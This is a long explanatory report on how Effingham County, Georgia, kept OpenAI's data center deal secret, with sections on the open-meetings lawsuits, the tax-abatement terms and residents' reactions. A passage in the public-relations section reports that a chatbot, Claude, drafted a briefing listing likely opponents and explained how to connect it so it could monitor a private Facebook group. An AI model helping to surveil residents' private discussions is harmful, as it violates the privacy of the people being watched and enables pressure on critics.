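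The plaintiffs can answer that the exception is for unexpected business, and OpenAI and county officials had agreed on the date of this vote in advance. An agenda is supposed to help people decide whether to attend, but "Project Gateway" did not indicate a data center, OpenAI or a tax break. Because the industrial park is called the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub and the county was extending a road there called Gateway Parkway, a resident who saw the notice might have assumed the board was voting on another warehouse or on roadwork.

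The NDA is a poor excuse for using the codename, because OpenAI had released Herndon from it before the authority sent the email. The plaintiffs have a better argument on this point than on the length of the notice, although the judge has a lot of discretion because the Act doesn't specify how much detail is required.

### What could the board discuss in private?

Georgia allows a public body to close part of a meeting, called an executive session, for certain subjects. Under the section of the law that FindLaw reproduces, a board can, among other things, authorize negotiations to buy, sell or lease property in a closed session. It can also vote privately on a property contract, subject to a later public vote. It can close a meeting to consider records exempt from disclosure, but only if it has no reasonable way to discuss them without revealing the exempt parts.

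The presiding officer must swear in a notarized affidavit that the closed discussion stayed within the exceptions, and must identify which exception applied, according to Justia's *2021 Georgia Code* (2021). If someone raises an unauthorized subject, the officer must stop the discussion.

None of these exceptions mentions tax incentives. The MOU was largely about OpenAI's taxes, investment and jobs, while the master developer had handled the land sale. If the board spent the alleged hour debating whether to halve OpenAI's property taxes, the plaintiffs can argue that it should have done so in public.

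The authority could respond that the tax break depended on who held title to the property, which made it part of a real estate transaction. It could also say that the board was reviewing exempt records or getting legal advice. A board must keep minutes of a closed session that list each issue it discussed, so it should be possible to establish which of these is true. The public can't read the minutes, but a judge can inspect them privately.

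At least one Georgia judge has questioned the stated reason for closing a meeting. In 2021, two Atlanta council members argued that a threat of litigation allowed them to close committee meetings to discuss an ordinance that might be illegal. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe refused to dismiss the claims against them, ruling that such a threat must be "realistic and tangible," according to *Judge Rejects Closed Meetings for Illegal Ordinances in Atlanta* (2021) in Atlanta Progressive News, whose news editor was the plaintiff. Her ruling concerned a different exception and came from a trial court in another county, so it does not bind the judge in Effingham.

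It is unclear whether the OpenAI representatives stayed for the closed session. If they did, that alone may not have been improper. The Georgia Attorney General's Office (1998) advised that a board discussing a land purchase could invite the owners and their agents. But that advice predates the 2012 revision and concerned a board that was buying. Here the authority was selling, and OpenAI would have heard its board deliberate while it kept out the residents on whose behalf it was selling.

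### Did the board ever vote on the land?

A board's vote in closed session to sell land is not binding until the board votes again in public. Before the second vote, it must disclose which property it is selling and on what terms.

Press accounts describe the July 21 vote as approval of the MOU and do not mention a separate vote on the sale. Octans allegedly received the deed three days later, and the public did not learn the $773.6 million price until November. Unless the board disclosed the terms of the sale and approved them in public, its failure to do so may be the plaintiffs' best argument, especially for undoing the land transfer.

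The authority can argue that it did not need a vote. In 2016, the board gave the master developer the power to sell, and the disclosure rule applies to votes in closed session, not to contracts that an agent signs. It is also far too late to challenge the 2016 vote under the Open Meetings Act.

This defense fits the wording of the rule but would largely defeat its purpose, because any public body could avoid disclosing the terms of a land sale by hiring an agent to make it. A judge who takes the state's policy of openness seriously may hesitate to accept that, particularly for a sale this large. The outcome may depend on whether the board itself took any action to approve the sale.

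How board members prepared for the vote raises a similar question. They unanimously approved a 26-page agreement, so they probably knew about it beforehand. Herndon's video calls with OpenAI were not meetings under the Act unless a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to do business, took part. He could also have briefed members one at a time.

It is less clear whether the trip to Abilene complied with the Act. The Act exempts inspections of facilities under an agency's own jurisdiction, which would not cover a campus in Texas. Other exceptions cover travel and training, but not if the members' main purpose is to avoid the rules. If a quorum of the board went and discussed Effingham's project there, the authority may have held an unannounced meeting. The reports do not give the number of board members who went.

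The Act's exemption for emails among board members is another possible gap. ACCG, the association of Georgia's county governments, warns officials not to use email to get around the law by polling members before a vote. The reports on the lawsuits include no allegation that this happened.

### What could the authority withhold, and did the NDA matter?

The Open Records Act gives the public access to government documents unless an exemption applies. One exemption, for economic development projects, originally let the state's Department of Economic Development withhold documents until it had a binding commitment from the company. Legislators appear to have since extended it to other state agencies, but not to local bodies such as Effingham's authority.

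If so, the authority needed a narrower reason to withhold records about OpenAI. The Act protects some trade secrets that companies have to submit to the government. It also protects appraisals and similar records about land an agency is acquiring, but the authority was selling land. The authority could probably have redacted sensitive business information, but that would not justify withholding every document about the project.

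The authority denied a records request that Kristen Stampfer made in the spring. The Statesboro Herald did not report which exemption the authority cited. If the authority relied on the exemption for development projects, the denial may have been unlawful.

Even the state exemption ends once a company makes a binding commitment, so secrecy is harder to justify after July 21. In September, some of The Current GA's records requests were still unanswered, according to *Georgia's biggest deals on data centers should not be made in the dark* (Miller, 2026). Tanya Miller, a state legislator who was then the Democratic nominee for attorney general, promised to enforce the open-government laws through civil suits and to prosecute officials who intentionally break them.

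An NDA does not create another exemption. The Open Meetings Act makes meetings public "except as otherwise provided by law," and a contract between an agency and a company is not a law. Legislators also decide which records an agency may withhold, and an agency cannot add to that list by promising a company confidentiality. Otherwise any company could avoid both open-government laws by asking officials to sign an NDA.

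But most of what Herndon's NDA reportedly required was compatible with the two laws. Neither makes officials announce that they are negotiating with a company, so he could agree not to volunteer that information. As IBTimes UK pointed out, confidentiality agreements alone do not prove a violation. The NDA could conflict with the laws when a resident asked for a record that wasn't exempt, or when the board had to tell the public what it was voting on. The authority then had to follow the law, even if that broke the agreement.

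Following the law would not necessarily have given residents a chance to object. On August 31, the authority held another special meeting, this time to amend the MOU and approve related tax measures. The Current's *Sunday Solutions* (2026) listed the time and place the day before, and residents attended. Officials told several who tried to speak that they could not comment, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). Raymond Carver, a plaintiff in both other lawsuits, said residents were "constantly being pushed out."

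The Open Meetings Act lets people watch and record meetings, but its section on access does not give them a right to speak. Miller's complaint that there were "no public hearings" is therefore a fair criticism of the process, but it does not show that the authority broke this law. An audience on July 21 could still have told other residents about the deal that night, before OpenAI announced it.

### The case for voiding the deal

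The Southern Environmental Law Center sued on September 21 on behalf of One Hundred Miles and five Effingham residents. The defendants are the development authority and OpenAI's affiliate, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The plaintiffs allege violations of both open-government laws and want the Effingham County Superior Court to void the MOU and invalidate the land transfer. The newspaper reported that such a ruling could delay the campus and possibly end the project.

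Zachary Hennessee, one of the center's attorneys, said he wanted to show that the laws are "not meaningless process or technicalities." The complaint's second paragraph cites board member Eric Johnson's remark that the public would have rejected the data center. Hennessee said the remark suggested a "particularly galling lack of respect for Georgia's transparency laws." It makes it harder for the authority to argue that using the codename was just a habit, but it does not prove a violation, since a board can follow every rule while hoping that nobody attends.

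The plaintiffs sued 62 days after the vote, within the 90 days the Open Meetings Act normally allows, which ended on October 19. If a board held its meeting unlawfully, the 90 days can start later, when the person suing knew or should have known about the violation, but no one can sue more than six months after the vote. The plaintiffs in the November 6 lawsuit, filed 108 days after the vote, would need that later start to void the MOU under the Act, although their main claims are for fraud and conspiracy.

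It is harder to say which violations make a vote invalid. Under the Act, an official action is not binding if the agency took it "at a meeting which is not open to the public as required." The authority can argue that its July 21 meeting was open to the public and that nobody came. On that view, a vague agenda might violate the Act without invalidating the vote.

The plaintiffs can point to the preceding paragraph of the Act, which requires agencies to vote in public "after due notice" and in compliance with the posting and agenda rules. They can argue that a meeting is open "as required" only if the agency has done those things. Their reading gives the notice and agenda rules more force, because breaking them could invalidate the vote. Without that risk, an agency would have much less reason to follow them, since the civil penalties in the Atlanta case were at most $1,000 for each official,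 a trivial amount compared with a $20 billion project.

When the center filed the suit, Herndon declined to discuss its details because he had not reviewed it. The authority said in a statement that it "remains committed to conducting its business in accordance with applicable laws." OpenAI declined to comment. The authority could raise the defenses above, but the reports do not describe any formal answer in court.

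On October 27, the plaintiffs asked Judge Michael Muldrew to void the sale agreements without a trial, Infobae reported. The Effingham Herald said the request was based on alleged violations of both laws. Judges generally grant such requests only when the important facts are undisputed. The facts about the email, the agenda and the missing website notice may meet that standard, but what the board discussed in private is more likely to be disputed. The judge could therefore rule on some claims and leave others for trial.

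As of mid-November, there was no date for a decision, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that site preparation was continuing. This work increases the cost of undoing the deal later, although OpenAI has known about the risk since September.

The authority might also argue that its August 31 vote fixed any earlier mistake, because it amended the MOU at a meeting that residents knew about. But the board reportedly voted on changes to the payments, not on whether to reapprove the whole agreement. If the original MOU was invalid, amending part of it probably would not make it valid.

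### A Virginia judge voids a data center agreement

In November, Judge Michael Doucette ruled that Botetourt County, Virginia, had violated the state's Freedom of Information Act when it moved ahead with a performance agreement for a data center. He rescinded the resolution adopting the agreement and halted any related work on the data center, according to WVTF's *Judge rules in data center FOIA lawsuit, orders construction halted*. The county said it was reviewing the ruling and considering its options.

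Doucette called Virginia's law "technical and strictly procedural" and said that "'Magic words' must be used and 'technical violations' are not excused." If Muldrew read Georgia's law that strictly, the authority would struggle to defend any mistake in its agenda or closed-session paperwork.

The Virginia ruling interprets another state's law and has no authority in Georgia. Georgia's Act helps the plaintiffs by making some votes non-binding, but only those taken at meetings that were not properly open, and it limits the time for suing. Georgia's notice rule for special meetings is easy to satisfy, so the Effingham plaintiffs would do better to focus on what the authority concealed than on how many days' notice it gave.

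The Botetourt ruling may be a better guide to what happens if the plaintiffs win. Doucette said the county board could fix the problem by holding a public hearing that complied with the law. Effingham's authority could likewise put OpenAI's name on an agenda and approve the MOU again. It probably would, since its board was unanimous the first time.

The land sale would be harder to undo. If Muldrew voided it, the authority might have to take back the land and return its share of the $773.6 million, some of which it has already promised to the county and the schools. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to buy the site again, this time with the price made public before the board voted.

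## What did the county give, and what did it get?

The agreement that opponents want a judge to void gives OpenAI a 50% discount on local property taxes for 15 years. In return, the company has to invest $20 billion and employ at least 400 people. The development authority expects OpenAI to pay about $870 million in those taxes over the 15 years and save about the same amount. Several benefits that officials have advertised since July, including $80 million for the community and this year's tax cuts, come from outside the agreement.

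### What OpenAI has to do

The memorandum of understanding (MOU) divides the project into five phases between 2028 and 2034. In each phase, OpenAI must invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs, according to The Current GA. The 400 jobs must pay an average of $80,000 a year, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, but OpenAI does not have to offer health insurance or a retirement plan. It can also count other companies' contract workers toward the job requirement.

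The average wage of $80,000 is good for Effingham. Transportation and material-moving workers there earn about $21.56 an hour, according to Coastal Courier's *Data centers vs warehouses*, or roughly $45,000 for a full-time year. But a few well-paid engineers could raise the average while a larger number of guards and technicians earn much less.

OpenAI has publicly forecast far more jobs than the MOU requires. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (2026) reported that the company expects 400 workers in six-figure jobs when the campus opens in 2028, and 1,000 by 2032. The MOU requires 80 jobs in the first phase, rising to 400 only in the last.

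The guaranteed payroll is $32 million a year, while the tax discount averages about $58 million a year. Over the 15 years, the discount amounts to $2.2 million per guaranteed job. Jobs alone would be a poor reason for the discount, and the revenue is a better argument for officials to make.

It is unclear what happens if OpenAI misses its spending or jobs targets. In *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia*, Spiess described $20 billion as the minimum the company must spend to receive the incentives, which suggests it could lose some or all of the discount by spending less. But press accounts of the MOU do not cover whether it would have to repay earlier savings or owe anything for missing the jobs target. These terms could matter a great deal if OpenAI built two phases and stopped.

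### How the payment works

For OpenAI to make a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), the authority has to take back title to the property, probably with OpenAI as its tenant. The authority already had a PILOT program for "qualified lessees," according to a draft of Effingham County's *Intergovernmental Agreement* (2024).

Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value, called the assessed value, and each mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value. If OpenAI finishes the first phase and the property is worth the $4 billion it cost, the assessed value would be $1.6 billion. At the school district's rate of 18.018 mills, the normal school tax would be about $28.8 million a year, and OpenAI would pay half of that, about $14.4 million.

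Schools are the largest part of the bill, but Herndon told The Current GA that the formula covers every county agency that charges property tax, including the hospital system and the authority itself. After an amendment on August 31, the combined rate is 32.537 mills, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Approves 6-Mill Property Tax Cut*. The newspaper's report on the authority's vote gave it as 32 mills, probably the same figure without the decimals. On $20 billion of property, the difference would be about $2 million a year.

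| Market value | Normal school tax | OpenAI's school payment | Normal tax, all agencies | OpenAI's total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $28.8 million | $14.4 million | $52.1 million | $26.0 million |
| $20 billion | $144.1 million | $72.1 million | $260.3 million | $130.1 million |

The payment also depends on what the property is worth. The county will reassess it as construction proceeds, but the MOU lets OpenAI hire its own appraiser to estimate the market value, subject to the county's approval. If the county accepted a value of $3.6 billion for the first phase instead of $4 billion, the schools would lose about $1.4 million a year.

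### Why the estimate is $870 million

If the whole campus opened at once and kept its value, OpenAI would pay nearly $2 billion over 15 years. The authority expects less than half that. It gave its spreadsheets to The Current GA, which did not report the assumptions behind them.

The phased opening explains part of the gap. If the five phases opened at even intervals from 2028 to 2034 and shared one 15-year term, payments would run for 15 years on the first phase and nine on the last. That would reduce the total to about $1.6 billion.

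Depreciation probably explains most of the rest. Much of a data center's cost is computer equipment, which loses value quickly. If equipment made up $3 billion of a $4 billion phase and lost a fifth of its original value each year, the phase would be worth $2.2 billion after three years, and the yearly school payment would fall from $14.4 million to $7.9 million.

New equipment would raise the payment again. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has described a design that lets the company replace and upgrade major computing components, according to the Effingham Herald. The amount the county receives will therefore depend partly on how often OpenAI buys new chips.

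At the commission's workshop in late August, County Manager Tim Callanan said he expected OpenAI to pay the county $2.5 million and the schools $3.5 million in 2027, rising to $27 million and $39 million a year by 2032 (Jarrett, 2026, *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*). The 2027 payments must be mostly for the land, since construction will only just have begun. The 2032 school figure implies property worth about $10.8 billion, so Callanan seems to have allowed for depreciation, unfinished phases or both.

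He was right to be careful. Officials in Coweta County, Georgia, first expected a $17 billion campus to generate more than $1 billion a year in local taxes but later cut the forecast to about $100 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026).

A state analysis that the Coastal Courier cited found that the average data center project in Georgia was worth almost $2.3 billion and brought in nearly $28 million a year in property tax. Effingham expects about twice as much money from a project that costs nearly nine times as much.

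### Does the discount protect the schools?

Georgia gives extra money to school districts with a small tax base per student, including Effingham's. If the campus joined the tax rolls, the district would look much richer and could lose some of that grant. Under the PILOT, the campus stays off the rolls, so the state leaves it out of the calculation while the district still collects money from OpenAI. This helped persuade Superintendent Yancy Ford. His spokeswoman, Tiffany Altman, called the answers the district had received "thorough and reassuring."

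Herndon made the same argument for the tax break, telling the Effingham Herald, "It was a way to protect the school." Protecting the grant is a reason to keep the campus off the tax rolls, but not to charge OpenAI only half the tax. In principle, the authority could have kept the campus off the rolls and still charged OpenAI the equivalent of the full tax.

The authority also said the county and schools would receive more money with the discount than without it. By Callanan's figures, the schools would get $39 million in 2032, half the $78 million that full tax on the same property would bring. The discount would leave the district better off only if full taxation reduced its state funding by more than $39 million a year, almost a fifth of its $211 million operating budget. The claim could be true, but officials have not published the grant figures that would support it.

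The fixed rate gives the authority a better argument. If local governments lower their rates, other owners' bills fall but OpenAI's does not. Officials hope eventually to cut the school rate to 10 mills, which they say is the lowest allowed. OpenAI would still pay half of 18.018, or about 9 mills, so its discount on school taxes would shrink from 50% to 10%. Then even a modest loss of state money could make the PILOT worth more to the schools than full taxation.

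If rates rise instead, OpenAI benefits because homeowners would pay the increase and it would not. The school district had raised its rate two years in a row before this summer, mainly because of health insurance costs, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Deal Could Cut School Tax Rate*. After 15 years, the campus joins the tax rolls and OpenAI pays the full rate, but the state grant is no longer protected.

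### What changed at the end of August?

The original MOU based OpenAI's payments on the 2026 tax rates, which local governments had not yet set when the authority's board voted on July 21. Officials had said OpenAI would not benefit from future rate cuts, but a cut in 2026 would have lowered the company's payments for the next 15 years. By late August, officials were planning a large cut for that year.

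The board solved this on August 31 by writing the rate into the MOU. The school district lowered its rate to 16.45 mills for everyone else, but OpenAI's payments will still be based on 18.018 mills. On $4 billion of property, that saves the schools about $1.25 million a year. The amendment also requires OpenAI to start paying on the land on January 1, 2027, before the PILOT begins.

The tax cut came from a separate agreement between the authority, the county and the school district. Over three years, the authority will give the other two up to $90 million of what it received for the land, with $21 million a year going to the county and $9 million a year to the schools. The authority and the school board approved their parts on August 31, and the county commission approved the agreement the next day. Commissioner Beth Helmly cast the commission's only no vote, saying she had too many questions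 and wanted more time with the documents.

The authority also gave up its own 2-mill tax for 2026, worth about $8.6 million. The county and the schools each cut 2 mills as well, for a total reduction of 6 mills, or $720 on an owner-occupied home worth $300,000. OpenAI's money does not account for all of the reduction, because the school board had already approved a cut of about 0.4 mills on August 20, when officials credited growth in the tax base.

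The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority (2026) announced that it would suspend its tax for as long as OpenAI's discount lasts. But a week later, its board suspended the tax for only one year, and it will vote on the suspension again each year.

The authority's attorney, Chris Murphy, had warned that "we can't simply donate" the money, according to the Effingham Herald. The agreement therefore lists purposes such as roads, water and sewer lines, job creation and affordable housing. Raymond Carver, who lives near the site, told commissioners that the county could face lawsuits to recover the money if something went wrong. His worry is reasonable while a court is considering whether to void the land sale.

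Paying the full $90 million and giving up its tax for all 15 years would cost the authority about $219 million at today's values, The Current GA calculated. Even then, about $130 million of the land money would remain. The authority declined to say how much it expected to have left and said it would announce "community partnerships" later.

### The officials' case

Officials mainly promise lower taxes for homeowners. In July, Callanan said the average homeowner's property taxes would fall by 40%, according to the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority. The 6-mill cut is about 18% of the combined rate used for OpenAI. The rest of the 40% reduction would have to come from Project Zero, the county's plan to eliminate its property tax on owner-occupied homes.

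The authority's payments would cover about $13 million of that plan in 2027 if voters approve a referendum this November. But under Effingham County's timeline, permanent funding would come from a new sales tax, which needs a second referendum in November 2027. Residents who stop paying county property tax would then pay more when they shop, although visitors would pay the sales tax too.

Callanan accurately called the $90 million a "bridge" payment. He expects that by 2032 OpenAI will pay the county more each year than the authority does now. OpenAI's payments can therefore support lower taxes in the long run if the company builds on schedule and the property keeps enough of its value.

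He and other officials also argue that a data center is preferable to more warehouses because its workers arrive in cars and pickup trucks, while warehouses bring semitrucks. OpenAI makes the same claim about traffic, and it is probably true once the campus is finished. But thousands of construction workers will come first, and the MOU allows construction until 2034. Warehouses also support other local firms. Transportation and warehousing companies spend about $24.5 million a year with Effingham businesses, the Coastal Courier reported.

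Callanan's confidence comes partly from the Google data centers that opened about two decades ago in Berkeley County, South Carolina, where he used to work. "You wouldn't even know they were there," he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, except that Google made a point of being out in the community. His experience is relevant to noise and traffic, but those data centers are from a much earlier generation. A traditional large data center needs about 100 megawatts, according to the Effingham Herald, and OpenAI has contracted for 32 times as much.

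### Did OpenAI need the tax break?

Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether the company would have come without the discount. The authority believed it was competing with other places, and a discounted deal that brings in $870 million is better for the county than getting nothing from a company that goes elsewhere.

A smaller discount might have been enough. The discount is worth less than 5% of the $20 billion that OpenAI has to invest, and the company paid much more per acre than Amazon paid elsewhere in Georgia. The site also had the right zoning and a utility eager to serve it, which are harder to find than a tax break. In January, Microsoft announced that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, so at least one large competitor thought it could build without them.

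The authority's estimate also omits some benefits and drawbacks. Sales tax on OpenAI's electricity could be substantial, but the county has not published a forecast of it. Georgia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which costs the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A state-commissioned review of that exemption, summarized in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), warned that rapid data center growth could temporarily strain the electric grid and local water and sewer systems.

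The Current GA found that officials have said little about the project's downsides for the public, notably air pollution from expanding Plant McIntosh. The estimate also leaves out losses to neighbors. Jeanne Seaver told the authority in August that her daughter had paid $480,000 for a house near the site and, since the announcement, had been offered less than $400,000. At $720 a year, the tax cut would take more than a century to make up that difference, though one offer doesn't show what has happened to the local market.

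### Promises outside the MOU

| Promise | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| $20 billion of investment | MOU |
| 400 jobs at an average of $80,000 | MOU |
| 1,000 jobs, many paying over $100,000 | OpenAI's forecast |
| 6-mill tax cut in 2026 | Local governments' votes and land-sale money |
| $80 million in community benefits | OpenAI's pledge |
| Up to $71 million in software credits for students | OpenAI's offer |

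OpenAI's largest promise outside the MOU is $80 million, which it says it will spend "over the life of the project" on local priorities such as schools, health care and public safety. A person familiar with the talks told The Current GA that the company had offered $20 million and raised it to $80 million in the last days before the vote. The MOU does not include the increase. Aaron McLear, an OpenAI vice president, said the money would come.

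OpenAI has committed $4.8 million for free breakfasts and lunches for the district's more than 14,000 students this school year, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals*. At that annual rate, the meals alone would use up the $80 million in about 17 years. Herndon has said the pledge is separate from the authority's $90 million.

The company also promised a yearly public audit by an independent firm and a "Georgia Community Compact" to record its commitments. The audit would show residents whether OpenAI had kept them, but could not by itself force the company to pay. The compact might, if the parties wrote it as a binding contract.

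The $71 million pledge is worth less than the stated amount. OpenAI is offering each college student in Georgia a $100 credit for Codex, its coding tool, and will not pay out or redirect unclaimed credits. The state's public universities, technical colleges and largest private universities together have fewer than 600,000 students, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform* (2026). Even if all of them signed up, their credits would total less than $60 million.

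### What could a public debate have changed?

By the summer, residents could have done little about the site's zoning or the master developer's right to sell the land. The state was reviewing the electricity contract separately. But the authority's board controlled the tax terms until it voted. Residents could have asked the board for a smaller or shorter tax discount, or asked it to require health insurance, count only OpenAI's own employees, or publish the penalties for falling short.

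OpenAI was evidently willing to negotiate. It quadrupled its community pledge within days, and its affiliate accepted a less favorable tax formula six weeks after the vote. Callanan said in July that a project could still be "tweaked or changed for the better" once it was moving forward. The county got design changes in the fall, when commissioners questioned the company in public.

By Callanan's account to The Current GA, there was also about a month for debate after OpenAI offered an official agreement. If the authority had published a draft then, someone might have noticed that the 2026 tax rates did not exist yet, or asked why the $80 million wasn't in the contract. The authority now needs OpenAI's consent to change the MOU.

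## What changed after the plan became public?

When residents learned of Project Camellia, they could still influence its design but had little hope of stopping it except in court. Over the next four months, OpenAI agreed to a longer noise barrier, and several neighboring governments paused data center development, but Effingham County did not. In early December, residents learned that Google had bought land in the county for its own data center.

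### What residents could still influence

At the July 23 open house, Commissioner Roger Burdette told two voters that the county commission had no direct say because it had nothing to vote on, The Current GA reported. He was right about the land sale and the tax terms, but the commission still had to vote on the site plan. Officials had already discussed much of the design with OpenAI in private. County Manager Tim Callanan told The Current GA that the spring talks had focused mainly on issues like environmental buffers and fire safety. He didn't expect many hurdles to the permits.

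Residents also had little information about the plan. The first form the county filed with the state left out most details about water, energy and the environment. Officials in Troup and Clayton counties filed the same form for other data centers that week and included estimates of tax revenue, water demand and traffic.

Residents also could not vote out the people who had approved the deal. Some wanted the county to remove members of the development authority's board. Commission Chairman Damon Rahn replied that members can be removed early only in limited circumstances, such as serious misconduct or moving out of the district. "We can't just remove them because of policy disputes or disagreements," he said, according to the Effingham Herald. Voters could replace the commissioners, but the next election was more than three months away.

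### The open house

The plan had been public for less than 36 hours when the open house began, and residents had just over 24 hours' notice of the event itself. Estimates of the crowd differ:

| Source | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hot topic, cool reception* (2026) | Several hundred | More than 100 protesters |
| Statesboro Herald | More than 500 | Hundreds |
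| The Current GA (2026) | Nearly 1,000 in total | About 300 of the total |

These figures are roughly compatible because people came and went for more than three hours. Even the lowest was a large turnout for a town of 12,000 on a day's notice.

OpenAI hired a local restaurant to cater the event, offered training in its AI tools, and set up tables where its engineers, recruiters and executives answered questions. Visitors passed through metal detectors and then waited in line to ask about water, electricity and noise. William McDonald, who lives in nearby Guyton, thought the answers were too general. When people complained to Herndon, he encouraged them to ask OpenAI's staff the tough questions.

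Many complaints were about the process. Chris Barber, who lives within a few miles of the site and works in artificial intelligence, told the Statesboro Herald that he saw the technology's benefits but objected to the location and the lack of transparency. His wife, Trivinia, who also supports AI, had learned of the project from a school district email. Both wore shirts that read "Say no to data centers."

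Mike Melton objected that officials had launched Project Zero, the county's tax plan, a week earlier without mentioning that a data center would help pay for it. He called this "subterfuge" and said officials were trying to buy residents off.

The project had supporters too. Nicholas Dowling, an AI consultant from Rincon, had already sent OpenAI his résumé and said he loved that the company was "engaging the community this early." Dozens of people asked about jobs. A few visitors who told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution they were neutral wouldn't give their names because they feared harassment from opponents on social media. Some supporters may have kept quiet for the same reason, so the mood in the room didn't reliably reflect opinion in the county.

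OpenAI executives made conflicting statements about how much residents' views could matter. When the company announced the project, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said "we have to earn the right to build this," according to the Statesboro Herald. At the open house, Aaron McLear, the company's vice president for communications, told The Current GA, "It's a done deal." McLear's statement was more accurate about whether OpenAI would build. A petition against the campus had more than 7,000 signatures on the evening of the open house and more than 10,000 by the weekend.

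### The August meetings

Residents packed the commission's August 4 meeting hoping for a discussion of the data center, though the Effingham Herald reported that it was not on the agenda. Some county officials had received threats by then, and deputies monitored the crowd. Callanan said the county had done nothing on Project Camellia since the announcement except issue a zoning verification letter, a routine document confirming that a use is allowed on a property.

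The commission also adopted its data center zoning change, Ordinance 2026-352, that day. Infobae reported that the county had presented it as a technical correction. If it was one, Callanan's statement may have been accurate, but people who had come to hear about a data center would surely have wanted to know that commissioners were voting on where to allow such centers.

On August 26, the Chamber of Commerce held morning and evening sessions, each with about 60 people. Three Georgia Tech professors appeared by video at the sessions to answer questions the chamber had collected from residents beforehand.

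The county held its own workshop on Saturday, August 29. About 70 people attended, and at times more than 100 watched online, according to The Current GA. Halfway through Callanan's 90-minute presentation, resident Al Levey accused him of using up the time to limit questions, and the crowd applauded. But the commission then let nearly 20 people speak, many for longer than the allotted three minutes, and stayed about an hour and a half past the scheduled end.

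Residents raised concerns including low-frequency noise and fires in the large backup batteries. They also asked for contractual obligations in place of OpenAI's promises. Burdette promised to "dig deeper and work harder" on the unresolved issues, but neither Rahn nor anyone from OpenAI attended, and the commission was not a party to the MOU. Two days later, the development authority amended the MOU's tax terms at a meeting where residents could not comment.

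### What the authority spent on public relations

The authority had prepared for public attention well before July. It hired Direct Communications, an Alabama public relations firm, on April 17, while Herndon was still under his nondisclosure agreement. The retainer started at $18,000 a month plus expenses and was due to fall to $9,500 by November. The Current GA found that the firm's invoices through July came to $77,000, including $5,000 in June for website development.

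Herndon said the authority had a small staff with no public relations expertise, and that the firm also worked on the authority's other projects. The firm's duties included "issue management," public presentations, digital ads and texts. In August, about 25,000 people in the region received a text linking to a website promoting Project Camellia.

Before the open house, someone used the chatbot Claude to prepare a "social sentiment briefing" for officials. The briefing predicted a skeptical crowd and listed likely opponents, including local environmentalists and Public Service Commissioner Peter Hubbard. The user also asked Claude to monitor a private Facebook group. Claude couldn't because it wasn't logged in, but it explained how the user could connect it. The briefing does not show whether anyone did.

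A public agency may reasonably pay for help explaining a complicated project, but the timing is harder to defend. The authority had been paying the firm for three months when it emailed the agenda for its July 21 vote to seven people. It could have used the firm to tell residents about the meeting, at least after OpenAI released Herndon from his agreement on July 13.

### The November 6 lawsuit

On November 6, the three residents who had sued over the zoning ordinance in September filed a much broader complaint in Effingham County State Court. The defendants include OpenAI, its affiliate Octans, the development authority, Herndon, Callanan, all six commissioners and Savannah Industrial Development, which handled the land sale.

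The lawsuit includes 11 claims, according to Infobae, among them fraudulent concealment and civil conspiracy. The plaintiffs allege that the defendants used nondisclosure agreements, misleading statements and closed-door decisions to advance the project before residents could object. They also say the project has lowered their property values and that buyers have reduced or withdrawn offers for nearby homes, according to Tom's Hardware. They are seeking damages and a jury trial, so a victory would not necessarily stop construction.

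To prove fraud, the plaintiffs will generally have to show that officials had a duty to tell them about the project or made false statements that harmed them, because keeping a secret is not in itself fraud. In April, Herndon denied recruiting data centers, and that denial is more useful to the plaintiffs than his silence.

The complaint also cites board member Eric Johnson's published remark that the public would have said no to the data center, and alleges that he said "we" are not a democracy. These remarks could help explain why officials kept quiet, but they don't show that anyone lied.

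The plaintiffs also allege that Rahn worked for Georgia Power as an information technology analyst and neither disclosed this nor abstained from votes on data centers and zoning. This would be serious if he still worked there, or had another financial interest in the company, when he voted, but would matter much less if he had simply left the job years earlier.

The racketeering claim is against OpenAI, Savannah Industrial Development and four officials. Georgia's Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations (RICO) Act allows people to sue if a "pattern of racketeering activity" has injured them. A pattern requires at least two related crimes listed in the law, such as theft, bribery and some kinds of fraud. Plaintiffs who win can recover three times their actual losses.

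Georgia's racketeering law is less strict than the federal one, Tom's Hardware reported, and prosecutors have used it in cases that don't involve the Mafia, including the 2023 election case against Donald Trump. But a violation of the open-meetings or zoning rules would not be enough by itself. The plaintiffs also have to connect their losses to the alleged crimes, and a campus of this size might have lowered nearby home prices even if the county had debated it openly.

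Infobae found no response to the complaint from OpenAI or the officials, and no court has ruled on the claims. Rahn had rejected similar accusations in August, when he challenged anyone to "prove me wrong" about secret deals. He told people who suspected wrongdoing to contact the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, the attorney general, the district attorney or the state ethics commission. Ben Michaud, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said the case challenged how officials and OpenAI had arranged the project, not AI itself.

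### The commission's votes in November

Commissioners had scheduled the site-plan vote for November 3, Election Day. Residents questioned the timing and a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026).

Burdette, who was seeking reelection that day, said he needed clearer assurances about noise and safety. The commission postponed its decision until November 17, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a voting dispute boosted a Georgia House winner* (2026) reported that the commission approved the plan on election night, but the newspaper's later coverage also gives November 17 as the decision date.

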